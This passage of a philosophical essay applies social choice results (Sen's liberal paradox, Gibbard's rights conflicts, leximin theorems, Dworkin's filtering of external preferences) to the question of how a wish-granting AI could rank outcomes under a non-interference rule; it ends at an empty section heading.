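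Mariotti and Veneziani present their conclusion as strongly egalitarian, which is surprising because the Harm Principle doesn't mention equality. Alcantud reports an argument by the economist François Maniquet that makes the conclusion less surprising. Maniquet proved that the original Harm Principle and anonymity together imply *Hammond Equity*, an openly egalitarian axiom. Suppose two people's interests conflict, nobody else is affected, and both people's welfare levels in one outcome lie between their two levels in the other. Hammond Equity requires society to rank the first outcome, where the gap is smaller, at least as high as the second. The economist Peter Hammond, after whom the axiom is named, had shown decades earlier that it leads to leximin.

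Maniquet's proof is by contradiction. Suppose society ranks (9, 1) above (3, 4), against Hammond Equity. If Nadia's welfare falls from 9 to 4 in the first outcome and from 3 to 1 in the second, she still prefers the first, so the original Harm Principle requires society to rank (4, 1) above (1, 4). But those two outcomes differ only in who has which level, so this ranking contradicts anonymity, which requires them to be equally good.

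Lombardi and colleagues reply that this proof fails for the Weak Harm Principle. The weak version allows society to be indifferent between (4, 1) and (1, 4), so there is no contradiction. They also give an ordering that satisfies anonymity and the Weak Harm Principle but gives no weight to equality. It ranks outcomes only by how many people have a decent standard of living. If a decent standard is 5, then (9, 1) has one such person and (3, 4) has none, so (9, 1) ranks higher. Philosophers call the view behind this ordering *sufficientarianism*.

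The reply shows that anonymity and the Weak Harm Principle together don't imply Hammond Equity. But for orderings that satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity, the Weak Harm Principle holds if and only if Hammond Equity does. Someone who accepts strong Pareto and anonymity but doubts leximin therefore has as much reason to doubt the Weak Harm Principle as to doubt Hammond Equity.

The argument for leximin depends heavily on anonymity. Without it, the Weak Harm Principle and strong Pareto allow an ordering that ranks outcomes by Nadia's welfare and uses Owen's only to break ties. Few people would defend that ordering, but many would reject anonymity as a test of outcomes. Under anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in whether Clara or a burglar has the welfare that comes from her house. A follower of Nozick can treat everyone alike under the law but deny that these two outcomes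 are equally good, and so avoid leximin.

### Does a ranking interfere with anyone?

Mill wanted to limit what society may do to a person, whereas Non-Interference limits how a ranking may change when someone's welfare changes. This distinction matters in Nadia's case. Her arthritis affects only her, but the choice between the workshop and the pool makes a difference of 5 to Owen. In Mill's terms, the use of a shared building doesn't concern only Nadia, so choosing the pool doesn't coerce her. Tearing down a workshop she already owned would coerce her, but an axiom about welfare levels applies in the same way whether the AI tears the workshop down or never builds it.

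An ordering can also satisfy the axiom while ranking serious coercion above leaving people alone. Suppose Priya is healthy, with a welfare of 9, and Tomas is dying of kidney failure, with a welfare of 1. If the AI took one of Priya's kidneys by force and gave it to Tomas, she would have 7 and he would have 5. Leximin ranks the forced transplant higher because the worst-off person would have 5 instead of 1. Mill's principle would forbid the transplant, since Priya has done Tomas no harm, and nearly any definition based on rights or boundaries would count it as interference. Yet the Weak Harm Principle leads to leximin, which is a strong reason not to treat the axiom as a version of the non-interference rule.

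Lombardi and colleagues describe a switch against someone in Nadia's position as an unjustified punishment. They accept that a utilitarian would have reasons to switch, but say the axiom isn't meant to capture them. But the AI switches because the workshop would now do Nadia less good, while the pool would do Owen as much good as before, and not because of anything Nadia did.

Sympathy for Nadia may also explain some of the axiom's appeal. In a similar case with a rich man in her place, two ways of spending public money give (100, 4) and (90, 9), with his welfare listed first. An AI that maximises total welfare chooses the first, by 104 to 99. Then his yacht burns down, and the outcomes become (51, 4) and (50, 9). The AI now chooses the second, by 59 to 55, against his wishes. The axiom rules out this switch just as it rules out the one against Nadia, but few people would say that the AI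 had punished him.

An AI could also avoid the theorems by leaving some outcomes unranked. If it ranked one outcome above another only when the change was a Pareto improvement, it would satisfy Non-Interference in full. It could never turn against Nadia, because it could not rank the pool above the workshop while she preferred the workshop. It would still have to decide how to use the building, but it could toss a coin, hold an auction or let the two take turns, none of which requires ranking the outcomes by welfare. The theorems apply to an AI that scores every outcome by people's welfare and picks the one with the highest score.

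### The size of the change

Even for such an AI, the result depends on which changes the axiom covers. Nadia's arthritis lowered her welfare by 5 with the workshop and by 1 with the pool. If it had lowered her welfare by 3 with each, the totals would have fallen from 14 and 13 to 11 and 10, and the AI would still have chosen the workshop. Alcantud notes that adding up welfare always satisfies a version of the axiom restricted to changes of equal size.

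A third possibility is that non-interference covers only changes that alter a person's welfare by the same proportion in both outcomes. If the arthritis halved Nadia's welfare in both, the workshop would become (5, 4) and the pool (2, 9). Adding the two numbers would now favour the pool by 11 to 9. Multiplying them would favour the workshop both before the illness, by 40 to 36, and after it, by 20 to 18.

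| Changes the axiom covers | Orderings that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Gains and losses of any size | With weak Pareto, only dictatorial ones |
| Losses of any size | With strong Pareto and anonymity, only leximin |
| Gains of any size | With strong Pareto and anonymity, only leximax |
| Gains and losses of equal amounts | With strong Pareto and anonymity, only adding up welfare, apart from how it breaks ties |
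| Gains and losses in equal proportion | Multiplying welfare levels, among others |

Mariotti and Veneziani have explored several of these alternatives, partly by treating what people receive as chances of success. *Opportunities as chances* (2016) argues from a liberal principle for maximising the chance that everybody succeeds, which means multiplying the individual chances if they are independent. But *Allocating chances of success in finite and infinite societies* (2012) uses different assumptions to support utilitarian-type rules, which add the chances. Suppose one treatment plan gives two patients chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives each of them 0.5. Adding favours the first plan by 1.1 to 1.0, and multiplying favours the second by 0.25 to 0.18. So an AI's designers can't derive a sharing rule from non-interference until they have decided which changes in a person's life should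 not affect the ranking.

Another way to avoid dictatorship is to rank outcomes by how many people have enough. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives three sets of axioms that lead to this ordering. The ordering satisfies Non-Interference for gains as well as losses, treats everyone alike and has no dictator. The dictatorship theorem doesn't apply to it because it violates weak Pareto. If 5 is enough, for example, it ranks (3, 3) and (4, 4) equally, although both people are better off in the second. Gains above the threshold don't change the ranking either, so once everyone had reached 5, an AI that used this ordering would have no reason to grant anyone another wish.

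## Can personal freedom conflict with what everyone prefers?

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a tiny amount of personal freedom can conflict with what everyone prefers. This is a problem for the non-interference rule, because an AI could grant each person's wish about their own life and still produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another it could have produced. That would violate the Pareto principle. An AI that stopped granting wishes once everyone had enough would violate the same principle, and most people would count that against it.

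### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts with choices that seem to be nobody else's business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like yours to be white. It should also let you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is nosy enough to have a view about it. Sen then sets three conditions for any method of turning people's rankings of outcomes into a ranking for society:

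- **Unrestricted preferences.** The method works whatever rankings people have.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes, which means that society ranks those two outcomes as that person does.

No method meets all three conditions without sometimes ranking options in a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. The third condition is weak, since it would be met if just two people out of eight billion could each choose the colour of one wall.

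Sen's proof uses a story about D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There is one copy, and either a man called Prude reads it, a man called Lewd reads it, or no one does. Prude thinks the book is indecent and would like no one to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude having to. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for no one to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

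Suppose each man is decisive about his own reading when the alternative is that no one reads.

1. Prude prefers no one reading to reading it himself, so society ranks "no one reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading it himself to no one reading, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society does too.

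Each of the three outcomes now ranks below one of the others, so whatever society chooses, it should have chosen something else.

The same thing can happen with any two people and any choices. Suppose one person is decisive between *p* and *q*, and another between *r* and *s*. If the first ranks the four outcomes *s*, *p*, *q*, *r* and the second ranks them *q*, *r*, *s*, *p*, then the first person's right puts *p* above *q* and the second's puts *r* above *s*. Both people prefer *q* to *r* and *s* to *p*, so every outcome ranks below another. If the two people are decisive over the same pair, they only have to disagree about it for their rights to conflict. The 2009 lecture slides *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, which share Sen's title, prove the result with weaker rights that protect a preference in only one direction. In the story, Prude needs only a right not to read, and Lewd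 only a right to read.

### When each person decides alone

The story is an odd example of personal freedom because there is only one copy. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) points out that only one man can read it, so somebody has to decide who gets it. That is a question about sharing, like the one about the plot beside the lake. If each man has his own copy, each can decide for himself, and there is a fourth outcome in which both read. The table gives Prude's value for each outcome first and Lewd's second.

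| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Prude doesn't read** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the prisoners' dilemma, with Prude cooperating by reading the book and Lewd by not reading it. Whatever the other man does, Prude does better by not reading it and Lewd does better by reading it. When they decide separately, only Lewd reads it, which is worth 2 to each. Both would prefer that only Prude read it, which is worth 3 to each.

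An AI that followed the non-interference rule would lead Lewd and Prude to the worse outcome. Lewd asks for a copy of the book and Prude asks for nothing. Neither request takes anything from the other man except the satisfaction of controlling what someone else reads. The AI therefore gives Lewd the book, although both men would have preferred that Prude read it.

The conflict arises because each man cares more about the other's reading than his own. Economists call a wish about how another person lives a *nosy preference*. Prude loses 1 if he reads the book himself and 2 if Lewd reads it. Lewd loses 1 if he doesn't read it and 2 if Prude doesn't. If either man cared more about his own reading, he would no longer want to swap, and there would be no outcome both preferred. Most people probably care more about what they read themselves. But a devout father and his unbelieving adult daughter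 may each care more about how the other lives, and an AI that served everyone would meet many such pairs.

Saari and Petron (2019) instead interpret the circle as a sign that people's choices create difficulties for others. One of their solutions is to let a person be decisive only if his choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on anyone else. In the one-copy story, each man's choice does push the other from his first preference to his last. But if an AI refused Lewd the book for that reason, Prude would gain control over Lewd's reading just by minding it a great deal. Mill's religious bigot could get his neighbour's church closed in the same way.

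One could also blame the Pareto principle. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), economists who assess laws normally assume that any reasonable notion of social welfare satisfies this principle. On that assumption, Sen's theorem counts against personal rights. Sen instead concluded that people with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle when it conflicts with those values. His view seems more plausible when people agree on an outcome only because each wants to run the other's life. But the usual reason for overriding a preference is that someone else objects, and in this case nobody does.

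### Does the theorem apply to chatbots?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Mishra concludes that no model trained democratically in this way can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should instead build models aligned with particular groups.

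The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because Sen showed only that liberty and unanimity conflict for some sets of preferences. Mishra's main example contains no conflict. Two people who rate answers disagree about whether a model should call a political party fascist, deny that it is fascist, or call its agenda complicated. The first prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then the denial. The second prefers the denial, then "complicated", then "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting their liberty means ranking "complicated" above "fascist" and the denial above "complicated". That gives a consistent ranking with the denial at the top. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, since both people prefer "complicated" to "fascist". The ranking would become circular only if the first person also had the final say between "fascist" and the denial, and it is hard to see why one person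 should have that right over what a model tells everybody.

Mishra also describes a student who doesn't want to encounter language she considers racist. Her preference is closer to a private matter, but a model can avoid such language in her conversations and answer her classmates differently. Sen's problem would arise if the students cared more about one another's conversations than about their own.

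### When rights clash with each other

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that personal rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose two colleagues, Hal and Greta, each own a white shirt and a blue one. Hal wants to match Greta, and Greta wants to differ from Hal. It seems natural to let each person's preference settle the choice between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of that person's own shirt.

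If both wear white, Greta would rather wear blue, so her right puts "Hal white, Greta blue" above "both white". Hal would then rather wear blue too, so his right puts "both blue" above that. Greta's right puts "Hal blue, Greta white" above "both blue", and Hal's right puts "both white" above "Hal blue, Greta white". This returns them to "both white", so every outcome violates someone's right. Sen's minimal liberty avoids this because it only has to let each person decide between one pair of outcomes.

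Gibbard considered a repair that protects only *unconditional* preferences. Hal would have a right to wear white if he preferred it no matter what Greta wore, but his actual preference depends on her, so it isn't protected. This stops rights from clashing, but it doesn't help with Sen's problem, because Prude would rather not read the book no matter what Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read it no matter what Prude does.

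Whether an AI can grant two people's wishes can depend on how they phrase them. If Hal asks to match Greta and Greta asks to differ from Hal, the AI has to disappoint one of them. It can grant both requests if they instead ask for specific colors, such as a white shirt and a blue shirt. But whoever asks second, knowing the other's request, can choose the color that gives them the match or difference they want. The AI would have to decide who asks second, or keep each request secret until it had received both.

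### Rights as limits on the options

Nozick replied to Sen that rights shouldn't be used to rank outcomes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than as goals themselves. He imagined a mob that will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a man for a crime he didn't commit. Punishing him looks justified if the goal is to have as few rights violated as possible, but it is forbidden if rights are side constraints, because his right limits what others may do to him even to protect other people's rights.

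Nozick applied the same idea to social choice. People exercise their rights first, each choice rules out some outcomes, and society may then rank whatever is left. Once Lewd has decided to read and Prude has decided not to, only one of the four outcomes remains, so society has nothing to rank. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, similarly argues that the problem in Sen's theorem comes from trying to combine people's preferences into a judgement about which outcome is best, not from liberal and Paretian values in isolation.

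An AI built on side constraints would therefore avoid the circle. It would let each man decide his own reading and use its own ranking only for matters that nobody had a right to settle, such as where to put the library. But Prude and Lewd would still get 2 each when they could have had 3. To get 3, they would have to make a deal, and Nozick had no objection to deals. He thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery. An AI that shared his view could arrange a trade between Prude and Lewd and hold them to it.

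### Rights as permitted moves

Several writers developed Nozick's idea using game theory. A *game form* lists the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of each combination of moves, but doesn't include the players' preferences. A person's right consists of the moves he may make and the moves others may not make against him. For example, a woman with a right to practise the religion of her choice may practise any religion, and nobody may penalise her for it.

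Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued for this approach with an example about shirts, which works well for Hal and Greta. Each ranks the four outcomes from best to worst:

| | Hal | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Both white | Hal white, Greta blue |
| **Second** | Both blue | Hal blue, Greta white |
| **Third** | Hal white, Greta blue | Both white |
| **Worst** | Hal blue, Greta white | Both blue |

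Hal and Greta dress at home, and neither knows what the other prefers. Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. For Hal, the worst result of wearing white is his third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is his fourth, so he wears white. Greta wears white for the same reason. She would have preferred to be in blue while Hal was in white. If she was decisive over that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, society has violated her right. But she chose her own shirt, so it is hard to believe that anyone has violated her right to choose one.

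If both were bold instead, and each chose the shirt that could lead to the best result, Hal would wear white and Greta blue. The outcome would change even though their rankings hadn't. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that a method which always turns the same rankings into the same choice can't easily represent a right of this kind. *Rights and Social Choice* (1987) also argues that the problem lies in Sen's framework, and that his theorem doesn't establish any conflict between libertarian rights and the Pareto principle.

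An AI that predicts Hal will wear white might lay out a blue shirt for Greta before she wakes up. She would like the result, but if her right is a right to choose, the AI has taken that choice away from her. An AI that respected rights of this kind would have to wait to be asked, even when it knew what the person wanted.

An AI would sometimes also need to know people's motives. Pattanaik and Xu observe that the right to criticise the government forbids others to do certain things as punishment for criticism. A minister may cancel a newspaper subscription because he finds the paper dull, but perhaps not because it printed an attack on him. An AI that cancelled subscriptions on request couldn't tell from the request alone whether it was helping to violate someone's right.

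Game forms don't remove the conflict with unanimity. In the table for Prude and Lewd, each man may read or not read, and the game still ends at 2 each. They can reach 3 each only if the game also lets them sign a binding agreement. The theory doesn't determine whether it should, so the AI's designers would have to decide.

### Trading rights away

Gibbard's solution to Sen's problem was to let people waive their rights when using them would do them no good. In the story with one copy, Prude could insist on his right not to read. But Lewd would then insist on his right to read, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude waives his right, the first step of the proof fails, and society can rank "Prude reads" at the top.

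If there is only one copy and only one man can read it, Prude may not need an agreement. If he gets the first chance at the book, he will read it, because otherwise Lewd will. Another Econlib essay, by the economist Pedro Schwartz, suggests that private property would also solve the problem. If Lewd owned the only copy, he could sell it unread to Prude for a high price, and Prude could keep it locked up.

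These solutions work because the book is scarce. An AI that could print another copy on request would undo them, since Lewd could take Prude's money and then ask for a new copy. When each man can have a copy, a promise isn't enough either. Once Prude has read the book, Lewd gets 3 by keeping his promise and 4 by breaking it, and breaking it leaves Prude with 1. Prude can foresee this, so he won't start reading unless someone can hold Lewd to the deal.

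Whether anyone should make this trade is controversial. In *Lewd and Prude*, Holbo (2009) thinks it is perfectly consistent with liberalism, because two foolish people are just using their freedom to make contracts. A commenter on his post replies that someone has to enforce the contract. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state must fine him, and imprison him if he won't pay. The commenter thinks a liberal state should refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts, such as those that pay drug addicts to be sterilised. Another commenter objects that the story makes sense only as an agreement between friends, with no state involved.

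An AI could enforce the trade much more gently than a court, without forcing Prude to read or punishing Lewd. It could tell Prude that Lewd will get a copy of the book on Friday unless Prude has finished it by then, and it could refuse to give Lewd the book for the rest of his life. But if the AI supplied all the books, its refusal would amount to a ban.

On the day of the trade, both men wish for it and it affects nobody else, so the non-interference rule requires the AI to arrange it. Ten years later, Lewd is lonely and wishes to read the novel. Granting this wish interferes with Prude only if the trade gave Prude a claim over what Lewd reads. The rule doesn't determine whether a person can bind himself against his own later wishes.

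Enforcement would also encourage threats. Lewd might have no interest in the novel but claim he was about to read it so that Prude would pay him not to. Anyone who knew what his neighbour couldn't bear could do the same. An AI that knew everyone's wishes could also find a vast number of honest trades. The devout father and his daughter, for example, might agree that he would give up drinking if she went to church. Each trade would leave both people better off by their own standards, but after enough of them, a great many people would be living as somebody else wanted them to. That would be a strange result for a principle that Mill designed to protect people from their neighbours' opinions.

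### What would Mill have done?

The political theorist Jonathan Riley has defended a Millian answer to Sen for decades. In *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* (2006), he applies the Pareto principle first to people's selection of a code of rights and then to the choices they make in compliance with that code. They may not use the principle to override the code in a particular case. Riley also distinguishes a right from how someone exercises it. Prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book, so if he reads it to keep it from Lewd, he is still exercising that right.

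The first step has a problem. Suppose Prude and Lewd could choose between two codes. Under the liberal code, each controls his own reading, and they get 2 each. Under the other code, each controls what the *other* man reads. Prude would forbid Lewd to read, Lewd would order Prude to read, and they would get 3 each. If we apply the Pareto principle to these two men's preferences, we have to choose the illiberal code. Riley could answer that a code covers a whole society and thousands of choices, and that most people would do much worse if their neighbours controlled their lives. That is probably true, but it assumes that most people care mainly about their own lives, and if they did, Sen's conflict would rarely arise.

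A Millian could also deny that what people prefer today is the right standard. Tarrant interprets Mill's "utility" as more than the satisfaction of existing wishes. People develop new wishes by making their own choices and mistakes, and they are later glad to have them, even if they are harder to satisfy. Mill's example was that a dissatisfied Socrates is better off than a satisfied fool. On this view, an agreement between Prude and Lewd about who should read has less authority, because freedom might have changed what each of them wanted. An AI couldn't use this argument and also treat people's present wishes as final, as the non-interference rule requires.

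Riley strengthens the protection further in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* (2024), where he holds that each competent adult has an absolute right to decide matters that directly harm nobody else without their consent. He reconciles this with Mill's utilitarianism by arguing that the pleasure people take in justice is infinitely more valuable than any pleasure that conflicts with it, including any produced by compelling someone for his own good. This makes the right absolute, but few people will accept an infinite difference between pleasures unless they already believe in the right. In *Reason, Freedom and Well-being* (2006), Sen acknowledged Mill's influence on him but saw difficulties in adopting Mill's whole theory because of its internal tensions.

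Mill held that individual liberty implies "freedom to unite, for any purpose not involving harm to others", provided that the people involved are adults and nobody has forced or deceived them (quoted in Riley 2008, *Rights to Liberty in Purely Private Matters*). So a Millian AI could tell Prude and Lewd about the trade and help them arrange it. Mill was more wary of enforcing agreements. In *On Liberty*, he rejected contracts of slavery because he thought freedom can't include the freedom to give up one's freedom. He also doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from.

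An AI that followed this advice would give Lewd the book if he changed his mind. Prude would know that, so he would probably refuse the trade, and both men would be left with 2. The AI might let them agree to a fine for backing out, or to a trade that lasts a year. They would then get some of the benefit of trading, without a man deciding at twenty what he may read at sixty. This seems better than refusing all such trades or enforcing them permanently, though it isn't part of the non-interference rule.

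### Can rights settle everything?

If an AI can't rely on unanimity, it could try to rely on rights alone. But Braham and van Hees (2014) prove in *The Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism* that no system of rights can meet four conditions at once: completeness, conclusiveness, non-imposition and symmetry. Roughly, the first two together require rights to settle what may happen without help from other moral considerations. Like Gibbard's problem, this one arises within the theory of rights, so giving up the Pareto principle wouldn't remove it.

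Kogelmann and Stich (2015), in *The Irrelevance of the Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism*, reply that the proof matters only if libertarians accept all four conditions. They show that some of the most prominent libertarians reject completeness and conclusiveness, and argue that libertarianism requires neither. Nozick, for instance, declined to say whether people may violate rights to prevent a moral catastrophe, so he left open the possibility that rights alone don't determine what people may do.

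This is a good defence of libertarians, who have never needed rights to settle every question. A person can respect his neighbours' rights and use kindness, custom or a coin toss to choose among the actions those rights permit. The defence is less useful for an AI whose only goal is to satisfy everyone's wishes subject to non-interference. Whenever rights left a question open, such as whether to hold Lewd to his promise, the AI would still have to give him the book or refuse it, and it would have no other principle for deciding.

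## Can wishes about other people's lives be left out?

Prude and Lewd's problem would disappear if the AI ignored what each man wants the other to read. If it counted only their wishes about their own reading, both would be satisfied if only Lewd read. An AI could treat everyone this way and count only what people want for themselves.

But wishes about other people vary a great deal. A grandmother wishes that her grandson would recover from leukaemia. A father wishes that his adult daughter would go to church, though she doesn't want to. A man called Victor wishes that his former wife's bakery would fail. The grandmother's wish is kind and the father's is disapproving, while Victor's is a *malicious preference*, a wish that another person suffer or fail. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes similar behaviour in economists' money-burning games, where some players are willing to make others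 worse off even at a cost to themselves.

The non-interference rule already forbids the AI from wrecking the bakery for Victor, but his malice could still affect what the AI does for others. If frustrating someone's wish counts as interference, he can object to every loaf the AI helps his former wife bake. If flour is short and the AI shares it out by adding up how much people want each outcome, his hatred reduces her share.

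### The case for a filter

Hare hoped that the victims' desires would outweigh the bigots', but *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* points out that they would not if there were enough bigots. Suppose that driving a family of four out of town would reduce each member's welfare by 1,000 units and raise each bigot's by 1 unit. With 4,001 bigots, driving the family out would increase total welfare. If the AI counted the bigots' pleasure at a hundredth of its strength, it would take 400,001 bigots. A discount only changes the number of bigots required, so the AI would have to leave their pleasure out altogether to rule out this result.

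The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, wanted to leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. As a utilitarian, he held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, once corrected for ignorance, careless reasoning and strong emotion. Malice can survive such correction, since Victor may know all the facts, think calmly and still want the bakery to fail. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate reason to exclude it. He thought morality was based on a general goodwill towards people, and goodwill towards Victor can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. On Harsanyi's view, Victor still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his malice is excluded.

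This reason doesn't automatically carry over to the non-interference rule, under which the AI grants a wish simply because someone has it. The reason still applies if the designers chose the rule out of goodwill towards everyone. If they chose it because they didn't trust anyone to judge other people's wishes, they need another reason to judge Victor's.

Dworkin proposed a wider filter. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He wanted to ignore all external preferences to avoid "double counting". Suppose Mei and Jonas equally want the only free studio in a building. Ten neighbours have no use for a studio but want Jonas to get it because they like him better. If the AI counts their wishes, Mei loses by 11 to 1 because she is less popular. Dworkin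 thought that this fails to treat her as an equal.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the ten neighbours is "undercounting", which fails to treat *them* as equals. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* agrees that the charge of double counting is circular, because the neighbours' wishes look like an unfair extra only to someone who already thinks those wishes shouldn't count. Dworkin later said the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

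His better argument is that a utilitarian can't consistently treat a Nazi's wish as one more taste to satisfy. The Nazi wants Jews' wishes to count for less than other people's, but utilitarianism starts from the premise that everyone's wishes count equally. The non-interference rule also covers everyone, so a wish that someone else should not get what they want contradicts it. The AI could ignore such a wish without deciding whether the motive was wicked. That would exclude Victor's wish and the father's but keep the grandmother's. It would also exclude a mother's wish that her adult son stop taking heroin, if he wants to continue, but a rule that forbids paternalism arguably should do that.

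This seems the best version of the filter for the non-interference rule, but it doesn't help Mei. There is only one studio, so anyone who wants Jonas to have it, including Jonas himself, wants her to go without.

### Laundering wishes

An AI could instead count every wish and rely on rights to block the worst results. *Laundering preferences*, by the political theorist Robert Goodin (2010, first published in 1986), starts from the problem that a theory concerned only with amounts of satisfaction gives no basis for distinguishing feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. Goodin prefers laundering, which keeps bad wishes out of the count, to rights, which block bad results after everyone's wishes have been counted. One of his reasons is that a government that weighs people's wish to humiliate someone has already insulted that person, even if a right then protects him.

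Goodin hoped to justify much of this laundering using people's own wishes rather than an outside moral standard. Some people wish they didn't have certain wishes. If Victor is ashamed of his spite, the AI respects him by ignoring it. People might also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else did the same. Most probably would, but Prude and Lewd wouldn't, because they get 2 each from leaving each other alone and 3 each from trading.

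Goodin argues that a sadist's own wishes imply that public policy should respect everyone's dignity, because someone who enjoys humiliating people needs them to have a dignity he can take away. If public policy gave his victims the same status as animals, kicking a man would please him no more than kicking a dog. But this argument doesn't apply to Victor, whose wish for the bakery to close has nothing to do with his former wife's dignity. And even a sadist of Goodin's kind would be happiest if the law protected everyone's dignity but let him violate it.

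Goodin accepts that such arguments may not exclude every wish we want to exclude, and that we may have to fall back on ideals that don't come from anyone's wishes. That would make the non-interference rule much less appealing. An AI with a list of bad motives has to decide, for example, whether a tenant who wants his landlord to earn less is motivated by envy or by a sense of justice. Harsanyi knew of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's proposal to count only legitimate interests, but he noted that Nelson gave no clear test for them, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

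### What happens to love and loyalty?

Dworkin's filter excludes kind wishes as well as malicious ones. Harsanyi at first kept kind wishes, including people's greater concern for their family and friends, but he later endorsed Dworkin's wider exclusion. Kind wishes can be unfair. A white man with no ill will toward black people may still take more pleasure in white people's success than in black people's. Counting such sympathies in law school admissions could keep black applicants out as effectively as counting hatred.

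In private life, though, the filter has strange results. Some people live simply so that others can have more, and Dworkin thought this preference was parasitic on external preferences and shouldn't count. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* points out that a planner who followed Dworkin would regard their frugality as a distortion and have a reason to make them consume more. The planner would also discourage environmentalists from recycling, because their satisfaction rests on moral convictions. Yet economists who estimated the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council never proposed leaving out Catholics, who ate it from a sense of duty.

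*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* would count a person's moral convictions where they affect how that person wants to live, but not where they concern how others should live. An AI could then help an ascetic live simply. It could also take a father to church, but it would not act on his wish that his daughter go too.

The grandmother's wish would still not count, but this does little harm, because the boy wants to recover too and the AI would treat him at his own request. People who want the AI to help earthquake victims also lose little if the victims can ask for themselves. The filter does the most harm to those who can't ask. If nobody may wish on behalf of a battery hen, or of people who will be born in 200 years, an AI that only grants wishes has no reason to do anything for them.

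Love also involves more than wanting someone to get what they ask for. A mother might want to give her son half her share of everything. An AI that ignored this wish would go on giving her things she would rather he had.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people's wishes about others may influence only how much weight society gives each person. If many people care about sick children, an AI could give those children's own wishes extra weight. The father's concern could raise his daughter's weight, but it couldn't justify sending her to church. This protects people from meddling, but if being liked raises a person's weight, Jonas will count for more than Mei, which is the result Dworkin objected to.

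### Wishes that mix both kinds

A filter also has to separate motives that are mixed in the same person. Dworkin gives the example of a white applicant who supports a law school's exclusion of black students. He may want less competition, which is a personal preference, or he may despise black people, which leads to an external preference. If both are true, he may not know how much each motive contributes to his support. Dworkin seems to have thought that objections to public displays of pornography similarly mix moral condemnation with mere distaste, and that the two can't be separated.

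People can also reword a wish about someone else as a wish about themselves. The father can say that he wants to be the parent of a churchgoer, and Victor can say that he wants to live in a town without a bakery. To exclude these reworded wishes, the AI would need a narrow definition of what counts as a good for the person himself. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* suggests that Dworkin may have meant only a person's own physical or sensory experiences. That definition would also exclude a novelist's wish that people read her books after her death, which few would call meddling.

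Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that the case against nosy preferences has to appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that any other preference will then share some of the features that make nosy ones objectionable. For instance, a man may want a quiet street only for his own peace, but if the AI gives it to him, his neighbours can't play the drums.

### Setting a floor

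The AI could also ignore suspect wishes at first and let them back in later. Vallentyne (1991) worked out such a scheme in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, with an example about music. Robert chooses what Maria will hear. She likes disco but not opera, while he likes both equally but enjoys making her listen to music she doesn't like. Disco is worth 60 to each of them. Opera is worth nothing to Maria but 120 to Robert, half for the music and half for her displeasure. Both choices total 120, so a utilitarian who counts everything has no objection to opera.

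Vallentyne first ignores Robert's malicious pleasure, which makes disco the better choice by 120 to 60. The final choice may then take account of everyone's full wishes, including malicious ones, but it may not leave anyone worse off than disco would. Opera would leave Maria with 0 instead of 60, so Robert may not choose it.

Now suppose Maria wants Robert to listen to opera so badly that opera is worth 70 to her overall. Both of them prefer it to disco, and Vallentyne would have Robert play it, although Robert's pleasure is as malicious as before. Vallentyne thinks nobody has grounds to complain. If jazz would give Maria 150 and Robert 50, its total would be higher than opera's, 200 to 190, but Robert would fall below his 60, so Vallentyne would still choose opera.

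Vallentyne's scheme needs a standard for deciding which wishes are suspect. He admits there may be no fact about what a person's wishes would be without the malice, though he thinks a moral theory could reasonably specify how to remove it.

### Kosoy's denosing operator

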